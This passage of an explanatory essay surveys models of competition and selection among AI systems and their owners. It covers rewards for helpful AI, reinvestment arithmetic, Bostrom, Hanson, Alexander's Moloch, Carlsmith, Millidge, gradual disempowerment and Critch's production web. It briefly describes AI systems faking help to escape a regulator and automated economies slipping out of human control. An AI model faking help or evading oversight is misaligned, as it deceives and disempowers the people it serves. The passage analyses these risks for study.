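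Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they considered plausible. Without rewards or self-repair, selection favoured enough help in only 2.4% of these combinations. A reward worth 20% of an instance's normal yield raised this to 36.4%. They warn that these figures aren't probabilities, since the ranges are only illustrative. Still, the comparison suggests that rewarding help in normal times does much more than waiting to rescue helpful systems after a failure.

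### What would make useful AI spread

In both models, people control something that AI needs, either electricity or repairs, but useful systems spread only if people also make more copies of them than of other systems. In Ely and Szentes's model, this requires buyers who can recognise a self-promoting machine and prices that make running it unprofitable. In Lo and Zhao's model, it requires rewards or repairs that go mainly to systems that help.

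The models differ in how accurate inspection has to be. In Lo and Zhao's model, 60% accuracy can be enough if the reward is five times the cost of helping, whereas even extremely precise signals fail in Ely and Szentes's. The results differ because Lo and Zhao allow only two behaviours, which people confuse at a fixed rate, while Ely and Szentes allow arbitrarily small deviations, and very small ones are nearly undetectable.

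Cowen's suggestion of paying by results partly closes this gap. Suppose that an AI instance could do 99% of a service and save 1% of the cost. If people pay in proportion to the help they measure, and their errors average out, the instance also loses 1% of its expected extra reward. Whenever *rB* exceeds *c*, it loses more than it saves, even if the shortfall is too small to notice. Paying by results is harder to arrange for a service whose value nobody can measure.

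Penalties are a less reliable substitute. Lo and Zhao consider a regulator who restricts the copying of systems it judges to be self-directed, but gets 10% of its judgments wrong. Helping uses 10% of a system's resources, faking help uses 15%, and escaping the regulator's reach uses 20%. Genuinely helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. At a 90% penalty, a helpful system keeps 81.9% of its normal growth after the resources used for helping and the occasional mistaken penalty, while one that fakes help keeps 85%. If the regulator halved its error rate to 5%, helpful systems would still grow fastest even at a penalty of 100%.

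## Whether growth crowds out other ends in the long run

Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, owners would use the proceeds differently. Some would spend part of them on art, leisure, charity or their families, and others would put everything into more machines. The wealth of those who reinvest the most grows fastest, so spending on anything else becomes a smaller share of the total. Several writers fear that this would eventually leave very little of what people value.

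### The arithmetic of reinvestment

Suppose two owners have equal fortunes that earn 5% a year. The first reinvests all the income. The second spends a fifth of it on other ends, so that fortune grows by only 4% a year. If the growth rates are *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub>, the second owner's share of the total after *t* years is

$$x_t = \frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{1+g_1}{1+g_2}\right)^{t}}$$

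| Years | First fortune (start = 1) | Second fortune (start = 1) | Second owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 132 | 51 | 28% |
| 200 | 17,300 | 2,550 | 13% |
| 500 | 39 billion | 330 million | 0.8% |

After a century, the second owner's share has fallen from half to about 28%. But this owner is about 50 times as rich as at the start, and now spends about half of the original fortune on other ends every year.

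In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) distinguished two ways a group can be outcompeted. It can lose its resources until it dies out, or it can survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. He considered the second outcome a disaster too, because the winners would use up resources that others could have put to better use. Someone who mainly wants people to live well, and doesn't mind who owns distant galaxies, may disagree.

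The two outcomes coincide once the total stops growing, as it eventually must. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that nothing can reproduce or colonise exponentially forever, because each entity takes up space. Suppose that machines wear out at 5% a year and that returns have fallen so far that the first owner must spend all their income on replacements. The second owner, who still spends a fifth of their income on other things, can replace only four fifths of the machines that wear out. The second owner's fortune therefore shrinks by 1% a year and halves about every 69 years.

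This assumes that both owners draw on the same resources. If each has a separate market where income rises only with the square root of capital, the second fortune levels off at 64% of the first (0.8²). The second owner then keeps 39% of the total indefinitely. Spending on other ends can also help growth, as when a company pays for its employees' education.

### A race between the stars

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what happens when nobody owns the resources ahead. He modelled interstellar colonisation, but suggested that companies exploring new concepts and designs might behave similarly. Colonists settle at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards further stars, which belong to whoever arrives first. If a colony has resources *R*, each seed costs *C*, and *A* seeds must set out for one to survive, the number that arrive is

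$$G = \frac{R}{C\,A}$$

Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and 100 arrive, so that the growth factor per generation, *G*, is 100. A rival could accept a lower *G* to leave sooner or fly faster, and would then claim the next stars first. Others could outrun that rival in the same way, until *G* falls to 1 and only one seed from each star survives. By then, the colonists at the front are using everything they find to go faster. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson likewise expected competition among colonists to favour the highest feasible rate of economic growth.

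The result concerns the frontier, and it requires colonists with varied values, colonies free to act on them, and no enforceable property rights in unclaimed stars. When Wei Dai asked in 1998 whether the pressure would apply only at the borders, Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said it would take a model to find out. *Space races* adds that colonists who travel very long distances between stops pass through few generations, so selection has fewer chances to act.

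In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argued that whether growth crowds out other ends depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Today's AI industry has far more coordination than the frontier he described, because land, chips and electricity have owners who charge for them, and courts enforce the contracts.

### What might win

Bostrom asked what kinds of beings would win a competition for growth. In one scenario, people copy their minds into computers and begin to outsource mental work. They stop doing arithmetic because a specialised module does it better, then hire other modules to choose their words and make their decisions. Anyone who keeps doing this work themselves loses out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In his other scenario, the winners stay conscious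 but do only repetitive work.

Play and art might survive if they signaled some hidden quality, as a peacock's tail signals health. Bostrom doubted this would be enough, because inspecting the quality directly may take fewer resources. Lenders, for example, already trust bank statements more than expensive watches as evidence of a borrower's wealth.

He meant both scenarios to undermine the belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it has produced us, not to predict the future. Anyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where evolution led to intelligent life, so we would see this success in our past even if it were extremely rare.

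*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) applies the same worry to everyday life. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the name Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" and used it for any contest in which competitors must give up something they all value. El and Zou borrowed the name for their experiment on AI salesmanship.

In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters none of them makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others copy him, and soon nobody earns anything.

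*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* calls the essay too pessimistic and suggests assuming that people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. If that means valuing a neighbour's dollar at five cents, it isn't enough to save the lake, because running a filter costs a farmer $299 after his own benefit and saves the others $999. He would have to value their dollars at about 30 cents. Even completely selfish farmers would vote for compulsory filters, provided someone enforced the rule, because it would raise each farmer's profit from nothing to $700.

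Alexander listed four things that hold such races back: spare resources, physical limits on what competitors can sacrifice, the fact that competition often rewards things people want, and coordination. He expected technology to wear away the first three.

### Those who welcome the process

Nick Land, a British philosopher, accepts much of this description but draws a different moral from it. In essays from the 1990s, he described capitalism as an artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human resources. In his account, people who think they are using capital to get what they want are its temporary components. He later used the name Gnon for whatever determines what survives. *Rationalist Gods* quotes him calling it "no less than reality".

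Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, is more optimistic. Its founders, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argue that physics favours systems that capture and use ever more energy, and that civilisation should do the same. They say they have no special loyalty to biological life. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen, who has embraced the movement, makes the more conventional argument that growth makes people healthier, richer and freer.

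The loop described earlier, in which revenue from AI pays for better models, gives some support to Land's description. But developers still make choices that the loop doesn't determine. For example, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026.

His approval needs a separate argument. He argues that every ultimate goal in nature began as something merely useful, so nobody can appeal to purposes from outside the process. He adds that a system that seeks more intelligence is also seeking what it needs to pursue any other goal, so its aim isn't arbitrary the way a desire for endless paperclips would be.

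But the origin of a goal doesn't settle what is worth pursuing now. Parental love presumably evolved because it spread genes, but parents who learn this don't usually conclude that they wanted to spread their genes all along. Bostrom notes that men who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as they could, and few do. He also asks us to imagine a plague that kills every mammal and so proves fitter than they were, though nobody would call that outcome good.

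The appeal to physics has a similar gap. A forest fire releases energy much faster than a living forest does, but that doesn't make the fire desirable. Andreessen's argument is stronger because it relies on evidence that growth has gone together with longer lives and less poverty over the past two centuries. During that time, though, growing economies needed healthy, educated workers and customers with money to spend. In the terms used for the arithmetic market, human welfare was a trait correlated with growth. Selection for growth will keep raising welfare only while that correlation lasts, and AI that can replace workers might end it.

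Accelerationists can still argue that nobody knows enough to choose the values of the distant future, so many competing systems are safer than one authority. This is a good reason to fear central control. But the argument defends competition by its results, and judging those results requires considering something besides growth.

### Growing first and spending later

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, sorted these worries into types in a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?* He thinks biological humans will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers, but that human values might survive anyway. For example, when a parent hires a guard to protect a child, the parent supplies the values and the guard supplies the labour. An AI system could replace the guard and still protect the same child.

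| Problem | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour can't compete | AI does the work for less | Let AI work for human ends |
| Good aims are hard to give to AI | Clicks are easier to measure than well-being | Technical work on alignment |
| Competition leaves everyone worse off | An arms race | Agreements among the competitors |
| Good values are themselves a handicap | A rival values expansion for its own sake | Restrain the rival |

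Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay conflates the last two problems. All the fish farmers sharing the lake would welcome an enforceable agreement, but in the last problem one side prefers things as they are.

Whether good values are a handicap depends on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with other aims can copy whatever strategy a ruthless competitor uses and use the gains for their own aims later. In the first example, the second owner could reinvest everything for a century and end with 132 times the original fortune. If that owner spends along the way instead, they end with 51 times the original fortune, having spent about 12 times it. Optimists about space settlement argue similarly that a probe must carry an enormous store of knowledge anyway, so adding instructions to build something worthwhile at the end would hardly slow it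 down.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is a rival he calls a "locust", which wants only to expand and consume. If burning a whole galaxy got you to the next one 1% faster, a rival that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips would still agree not to burn them, because it can't make paperclips from ashes. A locust has no reason to agree, so its competitors either fall behind or burn galaxies too and have nothing left for their other goals.

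The assumption can also fail in more ordinary ways. One competitor may lie and another refuse to, or the winning strategy may itself cause suffering. People who want to keep fragile human bodies alive have something to defend that their rivals don't. Competitors who don't care what their successors value avoid the work of making sure they have the right values. Those who never stop to reflect may move faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

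Delaying spending in order to grow can also change an organization's goals. A charity that reinvests for a hundred years needs managers who are good at growth, and they will probably choose successors like themselves. When the time comes to spend, nobody in charge may want to. Carlsmith describes a general pull of this kind, in which agents that come to value power or resources for their own sake gain a competitive edge.

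How much this matters depends on facts nobody knows. One reader of the talk saw about an 80% chance that defence will be easier than attack in space, in which case locusts couldn't take what others already held. The same reader estimated that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that people feel so sure about space warfare. But he admits that his argument is slightly unfair, since he can pick any imaginable rival, including one designed to defeat cooperation.

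He is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be intelligent, and they might be conscious if any mind that can model itself is conscious. He is less hopeful that such a world would have beauty or kindness to the weak. It might be about as good as wild nature, and people already disagree widely about how good that is.

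### When competition produces cooperation

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that harsh competition produces more of what people value than Alexander and Bostrom expect. In a talk published in January 2026, he pointed out that plankton compete for the same sunlight in much the same water, yet no one species has displaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it. Each new species also creates openings for further species.

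Human values arose from competition too. Friendship helps animals survive, curiosity helps them learn, and anger deters cheating. Societies turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty, which let large groups cooperate, and groups that cooperate tend to beat those that don't. Millidge also doubts Alexander's suggestion that spare resources protect values. He thinks that without competition, traits mostly drift at random, usually towards something nobody wanted.

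His optimism depends on conditions that make cooperation worthwhile. Agents must have roughly equal power, gain from trade, be able to communicate, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating is safe, because otherwise they would not need a general rule against it. AI systems would probably communicate better and remember longer than people. But some may become far more powerful than others, and systems that can merge or read one another's thoughts may not need trust.

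These conditions make cooperation among AI systems quite plausible, but they help people less, because people would have to be worth cooperating with. Hendrycks made the same point about reciprocity, saying that people will have little to offer a far more capable AI. Millidge's suggestions include connecting human brains directly to computers, which shows how far he thinks people would have to go to keep up. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as a price-fixing cartel harms its customers.

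### When institutions no longer need people

People could lose influence long before anyone settles other star systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a population willing to obey. If AI takes over these roles, the institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if every AI system follows its instructions and none tries to take power.

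A general strike forces a government to negotiate because the trains stop and tax revenue falls. If machines drove the trains and their owners paid most of the tax, the same workers could strike for a year with little effect. They might still have the vote, but the government would risk less by ignoring them or weakening their right to vote.

Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers can spend their profits on lobbying for weaker labour laws. Governments that depend on those companies for revenue have reason to agree, and AI-written media may make the change seem normal. A country that resists may fall behind rivals that don't. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital to catch the trend early.

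In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario in which companies automate their management one step at a time, because those that do can make decisions and close deals faster. Soon the automated companies trade mostly with one another, forming a "production web" in which machines make materials, tools and computers for other machines. Shareholders welcome the profits at first, but the web eventually becomes too complicated for anyone to judge whether it benefits people, and too entangled for anyone to stop. It could then use up resources people need to live, such as clean water and farmland, even though no machine was trying to harm anyone.

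Production for other machines can still serve people when no person buys the product. Most steel already goes to companies, and it ends up in cars and kitchens. Critch's story requires production to stop serving human customers even indirectly, which happens only if the owners keep reinvesting the profits or lose control of them. The story is therefore another version of the reinvestment argument, with companies in place of colonists. In practice, its weakest step is probably the claim that nobody could intervene, since a water shortage would be obvious long before it became fatal.

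### Ownership, votes and law

People can keep influence without being useful as workers. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments rarely cut their pensions, because pensioners vote and have a legal right to the payments. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, although much of the state's revenue then came from a resource that needed few workers. Both examples support the reply that laws and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them.

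The examples of pensioners and Norway are less reassuring than they look. Pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old and who would resist any government that stopped paying pensions. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, whereas several oil-rich states without them stayed authoritarian. No country has yet tested what happens when almost nobody's labour is needed, including that of the police and the army.

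Ownership might protect people even if their votes counted for less. A household with shares in AI companies would benefit from automation, and so would everyone if a public fund held shares on their behalf. But owners who live on the income from their shares fall behind those who reinvest it. If a household's shares return 5% a year and it spends 4% of their value, its wealth grows by 1% a year, while the wealth of owners who reinvest everything grows by 5%. The household's wealth relative to theirs halves about every 18 years.

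The household is still getting richer, and if it mainly wants food, housing and medicine, it may never notice that other owners' wealth is growing faster. But those owners could harm it by bidding up the price of things in fixed supply, such as land, or by using their wealth to change the law. Carlsmith makes the related point that markets meet people's preferences only to the extent that those people have money. A public fund therefore needs a rule about how much to reinvest as well as how much to pay out, and a government willing to follow that rule.

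### The price of coordination

Bostrom thought there were two ways to protect less competitive forms of life. One is to prevent competitors that care only about growth from arising. He considered this impractical, since some people are already like this and new ones would keep appearing unless society stopped changing entirely. The other is to change which forms of life succeed, for example by taxing the most ruthless forms of efficiency and subsidising lives that people value. He preferred a tax to a ban because society could still use the efficient methods where they brought the greatest gains.

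In the example of the two owners, an annual tax of just under 1% of the first owner's fortune would cancel the advantage by holding both fortunes to 4% growth. But if countries with a tenth of the world's capital refused to levy the tax, and their capital grew at 5% a year while the rest grew at 4%, their share would reach 22% after 100 years and 66% after 300.

This is why Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a powerful AI system or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. In his view, anything smaller would eventually lose to outsiders. Alexander hoped for something similar, a "Gardener" that would pursue human values from a position no competitor could reach. He doubted that an authoritarian state could fill this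 role while it still had unconstrained foreign rivals.

A singleton removes competition along with its benefits. Bostrom warned that an oppressive regime might become global and permanent, and Carlsmith adds the risks of stagnation and incompetence. He compares leaders who suppress every potential rival to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. Even so, he thinks the best futures probably require substantial limits on competition, at least from rivals that want only growth.

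Bostrom's argument concerns the very long run, and a partial agreement can last a long time before outsiders overtake its members. In the tax example, the countries outside the agreement take about 230 years to reach half of the world's capital. That would give the members time to persuade them to join, or to find a better rule. If AI made everything grow ten times as fast, at 50% a year outside the agreement and 40% inside it, the members would have about 32 years.
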